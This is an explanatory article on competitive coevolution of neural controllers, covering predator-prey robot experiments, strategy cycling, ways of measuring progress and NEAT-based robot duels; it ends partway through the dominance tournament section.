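# Competitive coevolution of neural controllers as a testbed for AI agents whose opponents also adapt

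## What competitive coevolution is and why its scores mislead

Competitive coevolution is a method for training artificial agents in which an agent's score depends on opponents that are also adapting. Usually two populations evolve side by side, such as predators and prey or attackers and defenders. If the predators get better at cornering prey, the prey face a harder task, and any new escape trick changes the predators' task in turn. A single population whose members play one another also counts.

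W. D. Hillis brought the idea into computing in 1990 with sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list of numbers in order. Hillis evolved the networks against a population of test lists. Networks scored by sorting lists correctly, and lists scored by making networks fail. Casas (2015), in *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing*, credits Hillis with the first use of coevolution in this kind of work but complains that the paper lacks proper measurements. In the 1990s researchers applied the method to neural networks that steer robots and simulated animals. Self-play, a close relative in today's machine learning, trains an agent against current or past copies of itself, usually by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Sun, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *MatrixWorld*, class self-play as a kind of competitive coevolution.

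In all of this work, agents trained against adapting opponents clearly change, and they usually beat their most recent opponents. It is much harder to establish whether they become better in general.

### Evolving a neural controller

A neural controller is a neural network that turns an agent's sensor readings into actions. Early ones were tiny. In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (1998), Nolfi and Floreano simulated the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot. The predator's network had thirteen inputs (eight infrared proximity sensors and five light detectors covering a narrow field of view) and two outputs, one for each wheel. Every 100 milliseconds, the network multiplied each reading by a connection weight, added the results to feedback from its previous outputs, and used the totals to set the wheel speeds. The prey lacked the five light detectors but could drive twice as fast.

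Nobody tells such a network the right wheel speed at a given moment. Instead, the experimenter writes all the weights as one long string and applies selection to the strings. Nolfi and Floreano gave each weight eight bits. The predator had 30 connections and two thresholds, so its string was 256 bits long; the prey's was 176. Each population started with 100 random strings, so most of the first robots performed badly. After the contests, the best 20 robots had five offspring each, and every bit in an offspring's string had a 2 per cent chance of mutating. Most mutations did harm or had no effect, but selection kept the few that helped. The cycle ran for 100 generations.

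More recent work makes better use of each round of tests. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) compares four training methods, using an algorithm that makes 40 slightly altered copies of a single parent network and scores them all. The algorithm uses the 40 scores to estimate which direction of change in the weights raises the score, then moves the parent a small step in that direction. Even the low-scoring copies inform this estimate, whereas the older scheme discarded them.

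### The two-population loop

With a fixed task, the score comes from the task. In coevolution it comes from opponents, and somebody has to decide which ones. A common recipe is the one Karl Sims devised for simulated creatures competing over a cube. Miconi and Channon, in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, describe it under the name "last elite opponent". For predators and prey it runs as follows:

1. Choose the opponent: the current champion of the prey population.
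2. Let every predator play a contest against that one prey.
3. Score each predator on its result.
4. Select the best scorers as parents, and make the top scorer the new predator champion.
5. Mutate copies of the parents to fill the next generation of predators.
6. Swap roles: every prey now plays the new predator champion, and the same steps follow for the prey population. Then the loop starts again.

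The choice of opponent depends largely on how much computation the contests require. In the doctoral thesis *The Road to Everywhere*, Miconi (2007) calculates the number of contests for a single population of N individuals. Playing every pair takes (N² − N)/2 contests, or 4,950 for a population of 100. Matching everyone against one champion takes only 100, but the standard for scoring then changes completely with each new champion. Nolfi and Floreano reduced this problem by testing each robot against the best opponents of the ten preceding generations. Other experimenters keep an archive, or hall of fame, of all past champions and draw opponents from it.

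Coevolution is appealing because the difficulty of the task rises with skill, without anyone having to design a sequence of lessons. If random predators had to catch one excellent prey, they would all score zero, and selection would have no differences to act on. Coevolving prey start out as clumsy as the predators and improve alongside them. Nolfi and Floreano also expected a varied stream of opponents to favour general skills over narrow ones, and constant change to stop a population from settling into a dead end.

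The other attraction of competitive coevolution is that it needs no absolute measure of quality. There is no obvious formula for how good an evasion strategy is, since that depends on the pursuer, but a contest can score it without one. Sorting networks, by contrast, can all be ranked on a single scale by counting how many lists each one sorts. Miconi points out that no such scale need exist for predators and prey, which makes Hillis's well-known success with sorting networks a weak precedent for them. Hillis's comparison with ordinary evolution was also confounded, because only the coevolutionary runs matched opponents by their position on a grid.

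### How an arms race can end

The hopes for coevolution came from biology. In 1979 Dawkins and Krebs, in *Arms races between and within species*, described how an adaptation in one lineage changes the selection pressure on another, which then evolves a counter-adaptation. If this continues in both directions, it may lead to a runaway escalation, which they called an arms race. They did not expect every race to escalate forever. A race may end when one lineage drives the other to extinction, when one reaches its optimum and so prevents the other from reaching its own, or when both reach a mutual local optimum, as they thought flowers and bees had done. It may also have no stable end and cycle continuously.

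Only some of these endings produce the ever-improving agents that engineers hoped for. The last one, cycling, does not, because populations drop and rediscover the same kinds of strategy without lasting improvement. Simione and Nolfi (2019) reviewed the artificial experiments up to that point and found that cycling was the most common outcome.

Extinction also has an artificial counterpart, called disengagement, in which one side wins every contest and scores no longer distinguish individuals on the same side. The losing population does not die out, because the experimenter keeps its size constant, but it stops evolving in any useful sense. If all 100 predators fail to catch anything, they all score zero, parents are chosen at random, and the networks' weights drift. Miconi and Channon encountered severe disengagement as soon as they tried a simple two-population version of their algorithm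 with win-or-lose contests. One of several remedies is to use graded scores that record how badly each creature lost, which can still distinguish individuals in a population that loses every contest.

A less obvious failure is overfitting to opponents, where an agent does well against the opponents it met in training and badly against others. Selection makes this likely because it rewards only what helps against current opponents. A population can spend many generations refining its response to one kind of opponent and then lose to a very simple opponent that poses a different problem.

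Overfitting can contribute to cycling if a population adapts to each new opponent and loses the ability to beat the previous one. In an intransitive game such as rock, paper, scissors, A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A, so a population that keeps beating its latest opponent may still return to the strategy it started with. The problem persists with newer algorithms, and *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) still lists intransitivity first among the well-documented pathologies of coevolving populations.

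### The Red Queen problem

In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen reported that, within any group of organisms, species go extinct at a roughly constant rate, even though accumulated adaptations might be expected to make later species safer. He proposed that a species' environment consists largely of other species, which also keep adapting, so each has to keep changing to survive. This is called the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run to stay in the same place.

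This makes progress hard to measure in a coevolution experiment. If the predators catch half the prey in generation 10 and half in generation 500, both sides may have improved enormously at the same rate, or neither may have improved at all. Dawkins and Krebs argued that today's predators may be no better at catching today's prey than Eocene predators were at catching theirs, yet an Eocene predator chasing modern prey might resemble "a Spitfire chasing a jet". A rising catch rate is also ambiguous, because the predators may have improved or the prey may have got worse.

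Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call graphs of current scores over time "effectively meaningless", because each point on the curve rests on a different set of opponents. As a verdict on progress that seems right. Such a graph does have one modest use, which is that a line stuck at 0 or 100 per cent gives disengagement away. (The vocabulary is not quite settled: Casas applies the term "Red Queen effect" to disengagement itself.)

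### Better against whom?

Miconi addressed the confusion by asking what "better" could mean when there is no fixed task. A comparison between two agents makes sense only when both face the same set of opponents, because the winner of a direct contest can be the worse agent overall. Suppose one agent beats every opponent except one, and that opponent loses to everybody else. The weaker agent wins their direct contest, but no engineer would want a training method that produced it. Miconi defined three kinds of progress according to which set of opponents is used for the comparison.

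- Local progress: new agents do better than their ancestors against current opponents.
- Historical progress: new agents do better than their ancestors against all the opponents that have appeared so far in the run.
- Global progress: new agents do better than their ancestors against all possible opponents.

Selection produces local progress automatically, because it tests agents against their current opponents. An archive extends this to historical progress by keeping old opponents in the test. Global progress cannot be selected for in the same way, because nobody can test against opponents that do not exist yet, so it has to come as a by-product of generalisation. According to Miconi, much early work assumed that local progress would add up to historical progress, and that historical progress would amount to global progress. Either assumption can be wrong. In some of Nolfi and Floreano's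 robot experiments, an archive made agents better against past opponents from their own run but worse against opponents from outside it.

Two tests are now standard for telling these kinds of progress apart. Both use saved copies of each generation's best agent after the run ends. Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller introduced the first, the CIAO (current individuals against ancestral opponents) plot, in 1995. Each generation's champion plays the opposing champions of its own and every earlier generation, and each result becomes a shaded cell in a triangular grid. Steady historical progress appears as a smooth change of shade, with the largest victories over the most distant ancestors, while regular cycling should appear as diagonal bands.

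In Nolfi and Floreano's master tournament, the best agent of each generation plays the best opponents of all generations, including later ones, and the results form a square grid. If both sides progressed perfectly, predators would catch all prey from earlier generations and prey would escape all earlier predators, so the grid would divide cleanly along its diagonal. The number of contests grows with the square of the number of generations, so a run of 500 generations needs 250,000. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon reduced this to 2,500 by sampling every tenth generation. They reasoned that an arms race is a long-term trend and would still be visible in the sample.

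A CIAO plot can show only historical progress. There is some disagreement about whether the master tournament can show more. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* accepts results against opponents from later generations as an indication of global progress, since the agent never trained against them. Miconi and Channon think it quite wrong to infer general superiority from any record of a single run. Their caution seems justified, because later opponents are descended from opponents the agent's population did meet, and they evolved in response to that population's behavior. Opponents from independent runs share none of this history, and both works recommend them for estimating global progress. The cross-test applies the same idea by having the best agents from one training method play the best opponents from another.

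The plots also need careful reading. Cartlidge and Bullock collected 22 published ones. Eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten were "tartan", an irregular patchwork of lines and rectangles. None had the regular bands that cycling is supposed to produce. They then evolved players for rock, paper, scissors, a game in which cycling is almost unavoidable. With a simple genetic encoding, the populations cycled about every 40 generations, and bands appeared. Irregular cycling produced tartan plots, but random drift through the possible strategies could produce them too. A tartan plot therefore rules out steady progress, but establishing that cycling occurred requires looking at the agents' behavior.

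### A worked example

A game with only two strategies on each side can show how the scores mislead. Predator strategy A1 catches prey strategy B1 with probability 0.8 and B2 with probability 0.2. Predator strategy A2 catches B1 with probability 0.2 and B2 with probability 0.8. The predator's score is the probability of a catch, and the prey's score is 1 minus that probability. Each side in turn adopts its best response, the strategy that scores highest against the opponent's current strategy.

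| Step | What changes | Predator | Prey | Predator's current score | Predator's average against B1 and B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | A1 | B1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Prey switch to B2 | A1 | B2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Predators switch to A2 | A2 | B2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Prey switch to B1 | A2 | B1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | Predators switch to A1 | A1 | B1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Step 5 repeats step 1. Nolfi and Floreano sketched this loop as a warning before presenting their robots, which then did something very similar. Every switch raises the switching side's score from 0.2 to 0.8, so each step brings large local progress. But there is no historical or global progress, because each strategy averages 0.5 against the two opponents that exist. Smoothing the current score over a few steps would produce a flat line at 0.5, the same line that a perfectly balanced arms race would produce.

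The game does have a resting point. Let the predators play A1 with probability p and the prey play B1 with probability q. The predators' expected score works out as

0.5 + 0.3 × (2p − 1) × (2q − 1).

If p is one half, the second term is zero and the score is 0.5 whatever the prey do. For any other p, the prey can choose a strategy that pushes the score below 0.5. The same holds for q with the roles reversed. The only equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, is therefore an equal mix on both sides. Best responses never settle there because they jump from one pure strategy to the other, and a small bias on one side is enough to restart the cycle.

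If we add a third predator strategy, A3, that catches either kind of prey with probability 0.6, it is better overall than A1 or A2. Selection against current opponents still rejects it, because one of the two specialists always scores 0.8 against the current prey. Selection against an archive that holds B1 and B2 in equal numbers would keep A3, because it averages 0.6 and each specialist averages 0.5. Without A3, the same archive would stop the predators from switching back and forth but would not improve them, because there would be no better strategy to find.

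### Three different goals

The example also shows that "the best strategy" has more than one meaning. The most familiar goal is a high average score against all opponents. In the game without A3, this goal can't distinguish between strategies because they all average 0.5. In other games, the average depends heavily on how many opponents of each kind there are. If nine out of ten possible prey strategies behaved like B1 and one like B2, A1 would average 0.74 and look excellent until the prey population discovered the one like B2.

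A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each side, from which no side can gain by changing alone. In a two-sided contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy protects against the worst case. In the original game, the equilibrium strategy is the equal mix, which guarantees 0.5, while always playing A1 can yield as little as 0.2. But an equilibrium may require randomising among several strategies, which Miconi thought a somewhat awkward answer to which agent is best.

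The Pareto goal, which is more cautious, is to find every strategy that no other dominates, called the Pareto-optimal set. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. Even after A3 appears, all three predator strategies belong to the set, because A1 is still the best against B1 and A2 the best against B2. *Solution as Set of Maximal Candidates*, a slide on this approach, notes that the set contains all three moves in rock, paper, scissors. The set can also exclude little in larger problems, and Miconi cites experiments in which it contained more than 75 per cent of everything the search had explored.

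What an archive can achieve depends on the goal. According to Miconi, Sevan Ficici showed that for Nash equilibria, historical progress does imply global progress. If a new solution really is superior against everything seen so far, it is also superior overall, and the search never has to return to a solution it has discarded. No such guarantee exists for the average score. Reaching an equilibrium is a separate problem from staying there. Benford and Lehre address staying there in *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms*, for strict equilibria, where any change by one side lowers that side's score. The equal mix in the example is not strict, since either side can drift away from it without immediately lowering its score.

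The 2025 comparison of training methods explicitly targets the average score. Miconi found that most earlier papers never defined their target performance, though it usually seemed to be the average against all opponents.

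## Predator and prey robots that kept returning to old strategies

Pursuit and evasion was an early choice of task for coevolving mobile agents. Miller and Cliff (1994) argued for simulating it because it demands continuous control of movement and causes some of the most common arms races in nature. In their simulations, they evolved the agents' eyes along with their networks. Floreano, Nolfi and Mondada report in *Co-Evolution and Ontogenetic Change in Competing Robots* that some of these agents could catch or evade competitors from some hundred generations earlier, but that not every run produced successful pursuers and evaders.

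It is unclear whether Cliff and Miller's populations cycled. Simione and Nolfi list their 1996 paper among the examples of cycling. In 1998, Nolfi and Floreano thought the paper contained too little data to tell, though they noted that Cliff and Miller had described both sides as specially adapted to their opponents' current strategies. There is much less doubt about Nolfi and Floreano's own experiments, because the two researchers recorded which strategies their robots used and when.

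### The contest

The experiments used a simulated square arena 47 centimetres across, with high white walls. The predator's camera had a 36-degree view, split into five sectors that each fed one input of its network. The prey carried a black stick, which the predator could see from anywhere in the arena when facing it. The prey had only infrared sensors, which reached three or four centimetres and did not cover its rear left or rear right. The prey's top speed was 160 millimetres per second, twice the predator's.

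Each robot's network was a perceptron that connected the sensors directly to the wheels, and its only memory was the feedback from its previous outputs.

Each contest began with the robots half an arena's width apart and facing in random directions. It ended when the predator touched the prey or after 500 network updates, which took 50 seconds on the real robots. The winner scored 1 and the loser 0, so a predator got no credit for coming close. Each robot had ten contests per generation, against the best opponents of the ten preceding generations, so it was not tested against strategies that the other side had abandoned more than ten generations earlier. Nolfi and Floreano did ten runs of 100 generations, each from different random starting populations.

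### Four strategies in a circle

In the best of the ten runs, scores in the master tournament climbed for a while and then dropped suddenly. These changes came at different times in different runs, so the average across all ten did not rise. In the grid of individual results, predators did about as well against prey from later generations as against earlier ones.

Nolfi and Floreano then looked at how the best robots of each generation behaved. In every run, both sides moved back and forth between two broad kinds of strategy.

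| Strategy | What the robot does | What it beats | Why it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chase (predator) | Tracks the prey and drives at it | Hide | The prey barely moves and cannot sense an approach from some directions |
| Run (prey) | Moves fast, avoiding walls and the predator | Chase | The prey is twice as fast |
| Ambush (predator) | Tracks the prey from roughly one spot and attacks only when it is well placed | Run | A fast-moving prey sooner or later comes close by itself |
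| Hide (prey) | Stays still or near a wall and tries to escape once it senses the predator | Ambush | Neither robot approaches the other |

The prey usually switched strategies first. After several generations with one strategy, they would suddenly change to the other, and the predators had to follow.

In the best run, prey took up running at generation 21, gave it up 15 generations later, and returned to it at generations 58 and 98. Predators discovered ambushing at generation 10, switched to chasing 28 generations later, and rediscovered ambushing at generation 57. These dates are good evidence that old strategies came back, but they don't perfectly fit the circle in the table, because ambushing counters running yet appeared shortly before it both times. Nolfi and Floreano warned that the real process was messier than the diagram. Each strategy was a family of similar behaviors, one beat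 another only with some probability, and a population could contain several at once.

They also measured the average speed of each generation's best robots and their distance from the opponent. On these measures the prey fell into two clear groups, while the predators ranged continuously from chasing to ambushing, so the division into two strategies fits the prey better. In both populations, however, early and late generations overlapped, as one would expect if they were reusing the same behaviors.

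Some prey found a compromise. They moved in small circles while waiting and ran as soon as they sensed the predator, which in principle should work against both chasers and ambushers. This sometimes failed because they noticed the predator too late, especially when it came from behind on one side. Nolfi and Floreano, in *How Co-Evolution can Enhance the Adaptive Power of Artificial Evolution*, suggest another reason the compromise did not last. It may have been decent against both kinds of predator but worse against each than the specialised response, so selection turned it back into whichever pure strategy suited the current predators. If so, the same thing happened to it as to A3, the all-round predator in the two-strategy game.

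### The same experiment on physical robots

Networks evolved in simulation can rely on tricks that would fail on real robots, so Floreano and colleagues also ran the basic experiment on two physical Khepera robots. A computer stored both populations and loaded one pair of networks at a time into the robots. A rotating bar overhead carried their power cables, and metal rings around their bases registered collisions. Between contests, the robots moved at random for five seconds to reach new starting positions.

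This was slow, so the populations had to be small. With 20 predators and 20 prey, 25 generations took about 40 hours of continuous running. Each robot competed only against the best opponents from the five latest generations. Unlike in the win-or-lose version, the score depended on how long the prey survived.

In exploratory trials, the predator's camera refreshed more slowly in dim light, and the prey exploited the delay, so the researchers hung a halogen lamp over the arena.

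In the main experiment, the prey of generation 13 moved quickly around the arena while the predator waited for them to come within range. By generation 20, the prey spun on the spot and dodged when the predator got near. A predator that missed made a small circle and attacked again, until it happened to hit the prey on one of its sides, where the wheels and motors left no room for sensors. Two generations later, the prey were racing along the walls again. The predators had not needed to avoid walls for a few generations and had temporarily lost the ability, so they crashed into them when they missed the prey.

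The physical run thus shows prey returning to an earlier strategy, but the scores swung only once in 25 generations, which is not enough to confirm a repeating cycle. Slides for the textbook *Bio-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, by Floreano and Mattiussi, describe the outcome as "limited observed progress with real robots". Longer runs were practical only in simulation. Floreano and colleagues continued some simulated runs for 500 generations, and neither species came to dominate, so disengagement at least was not the problem.

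Noise in the real arena eliminated some fragile strategies that survived in the simulator. Every strategy the physical robots used had also appeared in simulation, but networks evolved in simulation behaved differently when transferred to real robots. The simulator therefore seems a reasonable guide to the kinds of strategy that evolve, but a poor way to produce a finished controller.

The robots also showed that evolved strategies can differ greatly from what a designer would have specified. Cliff and Miller had rewarded predators for closing the distance to the prey, which seems a natural choice. Floreano and colleagues instead evolved simulated predators on time to contact alone, and found that they did not minimise distance. The predators held back and attacked when the moment was right, and one judged the prey's distance from how fast the prey moved across the camera's view. Prey did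 tend to maximise their distance. *Competitive Co-Evolutionary Robotics*, an earlier paper on the physical robots, uses similar comparisons to argue that coevolution does not optimise the objectives that seem intuitive to people.

### Giving the robots a memory of past opponents

Floreano and Mattiussi list three possible causes of recycled strategies: a lack of memory across generations, limited room for variation, and low genetic diversity. In their 1998 experiments, Nolfi and Floreano varied conditions relevant to the first two, but they did not vary genetic diversity separately and kept the population size and mutation rate the same throughout.

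To add memory, they used the hall of fame, which Rosin and Belew had proposed in 1997. Evolutionary algorithms had long saved good individuals so that their genes would survive. Rosin and Belew saw a separate reason to save them, which was to test new opponents against them.

Nolfi and Floreano drew each robot's ten opponents at random from all previous generations instead of the last ten, and left everything else unchanged. Master tournament scores rose throughout the run and ended close to the maximum. The best run still had two phases in which prey lost to most of the predators from a few generations before, but the overall pattern was close to an arms race. The robots used the same four kinds of strategy as before but stayed with each one for longer, which gave selection time to refine it.

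Rising master tournament scores are weaker evidence than usual for the archive-trained robots, because the tournament tested them on opponents they had already trained against. Nolfi and Floreano therefore added a cross-test. They took the best predator and the best prey from each of the ten standard runs and each of the ten archive runs, and had the two groups compete against each other. Both groups won more often against standard opponents than against archive-trained ones, so in the basic setting the archive produced more general robots.

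The advantage was smaller than the master tournaments had suggested, and it varied a lot between runs. This may be partly because of how Nolfi and Floreano chose the contestants. They picked the robots with the highest master tournament scores, so a standard run was represented by its highest-scoring robot even if the run lost that robot's strategy soon afterwards. An archive should look more useful if the last robot of each run is used instead.

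### Giving the prey a camera

The prey's poor senses were another likely cause of cycling. A prey that cannot detect a predator behind it can improve its escape only up to a point. Once predators have learned to exploit its blind spots, it is easier for the prey to switch strategies than to refine the old one.

Nolfi and Floreano tested this by giving the prey a camera with a 240-degree view, again divided into five sectors. They went back to using opponents from the ten preceding generations instead of an archive. Master tournament scores now rose significantly in both populations, even though the prey won most of the contests. Changing the prey's sensors was enough to produce a fairly long arms race.

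They then combined the camera with the archive. Scores in the master tournament rose even more, particularly for prey, which would normally suggest further improvement, but three of the four comparisons in the cross-test favoured the standard method, again with high variability between runs. Standard predators and standard prey both did better against archive-trained opponents than against each other. Archive-trained prey also escaped archive-trained predators more often than they escaped standard predators. Only the fourth comparison favoured the archive method, with archive-trained predators catching standard prey more often than they caught archive-trained prey.

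In the experiments, the archive helped when the prey could barely sense the predator and the populations cycled, and it probably did some harm when the prey could see and an arms race was already under way. Later papers often cite only the second result, which makes the archive look like a bad idea in general.

Nolfi and Floreano's explanation is that an archive gradually weakens the selection pressure from current opponents. By generation 100, a robot whose ten opponents are drawn evenly from all earlier generations meets, on average, only about one from the latest ten generations, whereas under the standard method all ten come from those generations. If opponents improve steadily, much of the archive-trained robot's score depends on contests against weak old opponents. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by varying the share of recent opponents. Later archive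 methods use more careful rules for choosing which opponents to keep and use.

### Richer surroundings and evolving bodies

The arena could also affect cycling. Avoiding obstacles is useful whatever the opponent does, so a mutation that switches strategy but destroys this ability has a drawback. The physical predators that lost the ability to avoid walls show what can happen when the surroundings select too weakly for such skills. Nolfi and Floreano expected a richer environment to make sudden switches less beneficial and so delay cycling.

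Nolfi and Floreano replaced ten contests in one arena with two contests in each of five. The arenas measured from 35 to 60 centimetres across, three contained small cylindrical obstacles, and one of those also had an inner wall with a doorway. The prey had no camera and there was no archive. Scores in the master tournament rose significantly in some of the ten runs, but on average they rose only slightly, and only in the first 20 generations. The effect was much weaker than that of the camera. They also saw a limit to this approach, since the opponent matters less as the fixed surroundings determine more of a robot's success.

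Better sensors may prolong an arms race, and some experiments have let evolution design the sensors too. In Cliff and Miller's simulations, pursuers usually evolved eyes at the front, like cheetahs, and evaders evolved eyes that pointed sideways or backwards, like gazelles. Buason and Ziemke later extended Nolfi and Floreano's set-up in twenty-one simulation experiments, gradually letting evolution control more features of the robots' bodies. When the camera's viewing angle and range could evolve, predators developed a narrow, long-range view and prey a wide, short-range one.

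In a 2012 review of the predator and prey experiments, Nolfi concludes from such results that evolving bodies and sensors is a crucial requirement for more effective and general solutions. This goes further than the evidence. The results show that each side evolved eyes suited to its role, and that similar eyes evolved for each role in different simulations. But a population could evolve excellent eyes early on and then cycle between strategies that use them. Nolfi and Floreano's camera experiment is better evidence that sensors affect progress, because it compared otherwise identical runs and tracked their master tournament scores.

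### Evolving against one fixed champion

Besides comparing forms of coevolution, Nolfi and Floreano tested whether coevolution could solve problems that ordinary evolution could not. They stopped the best coevolved prey from evolving and evolved new predators against them, starting from random networks. They did the same with new prey against the best coevolved predators. In each of 100 generations, every new robot had ten contests against the same opponent.

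In the conditions described so far, ordinary evolution always produced predators and prey with perfect or nearly perfect scores, even against champions from the runs that showed clear signs of an arms race.

Nolfi and Floreano had to change the robots and the arena to find a harder problem. They removed the cameras, put a small lamp on top of each robot, and let each robot use eight light sensors to estimate where the other was. The arena was 60 centimetres across and contained 13 cylindrical obstacles. Most of the prey that coevolved there waited until the predator was about ten centimetres away before fleeing, which drew the predator into a chase it was unlikely to win.

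Ordinary evolution failed against these prey in eight runs out of ten. The best predators from those eight runs caught their prey less than 15 per cent of the time, whereas coevolved predators managed at least 25 per cent in nine runs out of ten. The runs failed because nearly all the random predators scored zero at the start. Occasionally one caught its prey by luck, but its offspring usually failed to repeat the catch. The coevolved predators avoided this problem because they started against clumsy prey.

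This is a real advantage, and the one Nolfi and Floreano had hoped for. But ordinary evolution might also have produced such predators if the score had given credit for getting close to the prey, or if the predators had faced a planned sequence of increasingly difficult prey. Nolfi and Floreano discuss both remedies and object that the experimenter then has to design the training, perhaps on wrong assumptions. The advantage was also limited to predators, because ordinary evolution still produced very effective prey against the best coevolved predators in the new arena.

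Nolfi's 2012 review reports that coevolution is more likely to produce predators that can catch high-performing prey. This result was the exception in the original experiments, and the review does not mention that getting it required different sensors and a more complex arena.

### Was cycling the right outcome?

Nolfi and Floreano found that even their most general robots lost to simple specialists that ordinary evolution could produce from scratch. This led them to argue that some contests may have no strategy that beats all the others. The best a population can do in such a contest is to have the right answer to its current opponent and change quickly when the opponent changes. A cycling population does this, so on this view cycling is an optimal solution. Floreano and colleagues, who write that "the optimum is always now", make the same case.

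A very large test by Floreano and colleagues gives the premise some further support. They took the 22 connection weights and thresholds of the prey's network, kept their sizes fixed, and tried every combination of positive and negative signs, which gave 4,194,304 different prey. Each prey met nine predators, the best of each of the first eight generations and the best of generation 20, in almost 40 million contests overall. When the prey were sorted into 100 groups with similar genes, every group always contained several with the maximum score, so none of the nine predators was close to unbeatable. But each pair met only once, from the same starting position, so some of these prey may have escaped by luck and might have been caught if they had started at another angle.

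However, even if every champion has some opponent that beats it, this shows only that no champion found so far is perfect. Some champions may still be better than others, and something better than cycling may have been available. A predator might lose to a prey evolved specifically to defeat it and still catch many more kinds of prey than its ancestors could, which would make it a clear improvement if the goal is a high average score.

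The archive experiment also poses a problem for the argument. It used the same robots, arena and kind of network as the basic experiment, but produced more general robots, as measured by its cross-test. Better strategies therefore existed in the setting where the standard populations cycled. Nolfi and Floreano's full claim allows for this, since they say that cycling should also occur when general strategies exist but are too unlikely to be found. Cycling may then still be a sensible response to a limited search, but it no longer shows that the contest has no better strategies.

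Whether cycling is acceptable also depends on what happens to the robots afterwards. Specialists are acceptable in a population that keeps evolving, because their descendants will adapt when the opponent changes. If an engineer takes one robot out of the population and stops its evolution, it can no longer adapt, so a more general robot is preferable, even if it never has the highest score in any generation. A robot that chose unpredictably between strategies might also be safer than any specialist, as the equal mix was in the two-strategy game, but these small networks had no built-in source of randomness.

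Nolfi and Floreano predicted that if cycling rewards lineages that can switch strategies quickly, the cycles should become shorter over the generations. In the best run, the prey returned to running 37 and then 40 generations after last adopting it. These intervals show no sign of shortening, but two intervals from a single run are weak evidence. Nolfi and Floreano also speculated that cycling would eventually favour robots that could switch strategy within their own lifetime.

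## The robot duel, with networks that grow as they compete

Nolfi and Floreano varied the sensors, the arena and the choice of opponents, but the number of connections in a robot's network stayed fixed within each run. Stanley and Miikkulainen (2004) argued in *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* that this fixed size is itself a cause of cycling, because a good strategy takes up the whole network and evolution cannot then improve the network without damaging something it already does.

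Suppose a robot has learned to dodge left around attackers, and the attackers start to cover that side. Evolution can retune the network to dodge right, but the robot then loses if the old kind of attacker returns. A network that could add connections might learn to dodge right and keep the ability to dodge left. Stanley and Miikkulainen call this kind of growth complexification.

Another, more practical argument for growing networks is that nobody knows in advance how large a network the best strategy needs. If the size is fixed, a small network limits what the robot can ever do, while a large one forces evolution to tune hundreds of weights at once. If networks start small and grow, the experimenter doesn't have to guess the right size.

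The two arguments lead to different predictions about a large fixed network. It should help if overwriting is the main problem, because it has spare capacity, but hurt if the main problem is tuning too many weights.

### How NEAT grows a network

The method is called NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies (NEAT). Stanley and Miikkulainen (2002) had already introduced it for tasks without an adapting opponent, such as balancing two poles at once.

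Every network starts without hidden nodes, the units between sensors and motors. In the duel, 12 sensors and one constant input each connect directly to three outputs, which makes 39 connections. The starting networks differ only in their random weights.

Most mutations change weights, but two kinds add structure. One connects two unconnected nodes. The other splits an existing connection by switching it off and routing the signal through a new node. The connection into the new node gets a weight of 1, and the connection out of it gets the old weight, so at first the robot behaves almost as before. In the duel experiments, the probability of adding a connection was 0.1 and the probability of adding a node was 0.01.

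NEAT also combines genes from two parents, which is awkward when their networks have different shapes. To handle this, it gives each new connection gene a serial number, called an innovation number, which descendants inherit. Two genes with the same number have the same origin, so NEAT can line them up without analysing either network. Offspring get a mix of the matching genes and take the unmatched ones from the higher-scoring parent.

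New structure usually lowers a network's score at first, because its weights need several generations of tuning. In open competition it would soon disappear. NEAT protects it by sorting networks into species and making them compete mainly with members of their own species. For the duel, the distance between two networks was

δ = U + 2W,

where U is the number of unmatched genes and W is the average difference in weight between the matched ones. A network joined a species if its distance from a randomly chosen member was below a threshold, initially 3. Two extra genes and an average weight difference of 0.5 give a distance of exactly 3, which is just enough to keep two networks apart. NEAT adjusted the threshold to maintain about ten species in each population of 256. It also divided each network's score by the size of its species, which made it hard for one successful species to take over.

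### The duel

Either robot can be the hunter in the duel, whereas predators and prey have fixed roles. Two simulated robots start on opposite sides of a board, facing away from each other, with nine pieces of food laid out symmetrically. Driving and turning use energy, and food restores it. The robots never run out of energy, so it matters only when they touch, when the one with more energy wins. Each robot has five sensors for food, five for its opponent, one for walls and one for the difference in energy between the two robots.

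If neither robot wins within 750 time steps, neither scores. This rule matters because a robot can save energy by doing nothing. The University of Texas at Austin's *NEAT Robot Competitive Coevolution Demo*, which presents a preliminary run, includes a game in which the champions of generations 20 and 50 both sit still, each waiting for the other to waste energy.

Stanley and Miikkulainen evolved two populations against each other. Each network met 12 opponents from the other population: the champions of its four best species and eight random picks from an archive. It played each opponent from both sides of the board, 24 games in all, and got one point per win.

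The experiment consisted of 33 runs of 500 generations, each of which took between five and ten days. Networks could grow in 13 runs, stayed a fixed size in 15, and started large and could only lose connections in the other five. All 33 runs sampled opponents the same way, with two-thirds of every network's games played against archived opponents. The experiment can therefore show what growth adds when an archive is already in use, but not whether growth alone would stop populations from cycling.

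### A tournament for dominant strategies

A full master tournament would have been too slow. Stanley and Miikkulainen also objected that it only counts victories. If A beats 499 of 500 opponents and B beats 498, the master tournament places A higher even if B beats A. They used a stricter test, the dominance tournament, which works as follows:

1. In each generation, the best networks of the two populations play 288 games, and the winner becomes the generation champion.
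2. The champion of the first generation is the first dominant strategy.
3. Every later champion plays 288 games against each dominant strategy found so far. If it wins more games than each of them, it becomes the next dominant strategy. One lost comparison is enough to exclude it.

For these games, the experimenters added two pieces of food to the usual nine, one in each half of the board. Each added piece could be in any of 12 places, which gives 144 layouts, and the networks played every layout from both sides. A run that reaches 15 dominance levels needs at most about 8,000 comparisons, while the master tournament needs 250,000.

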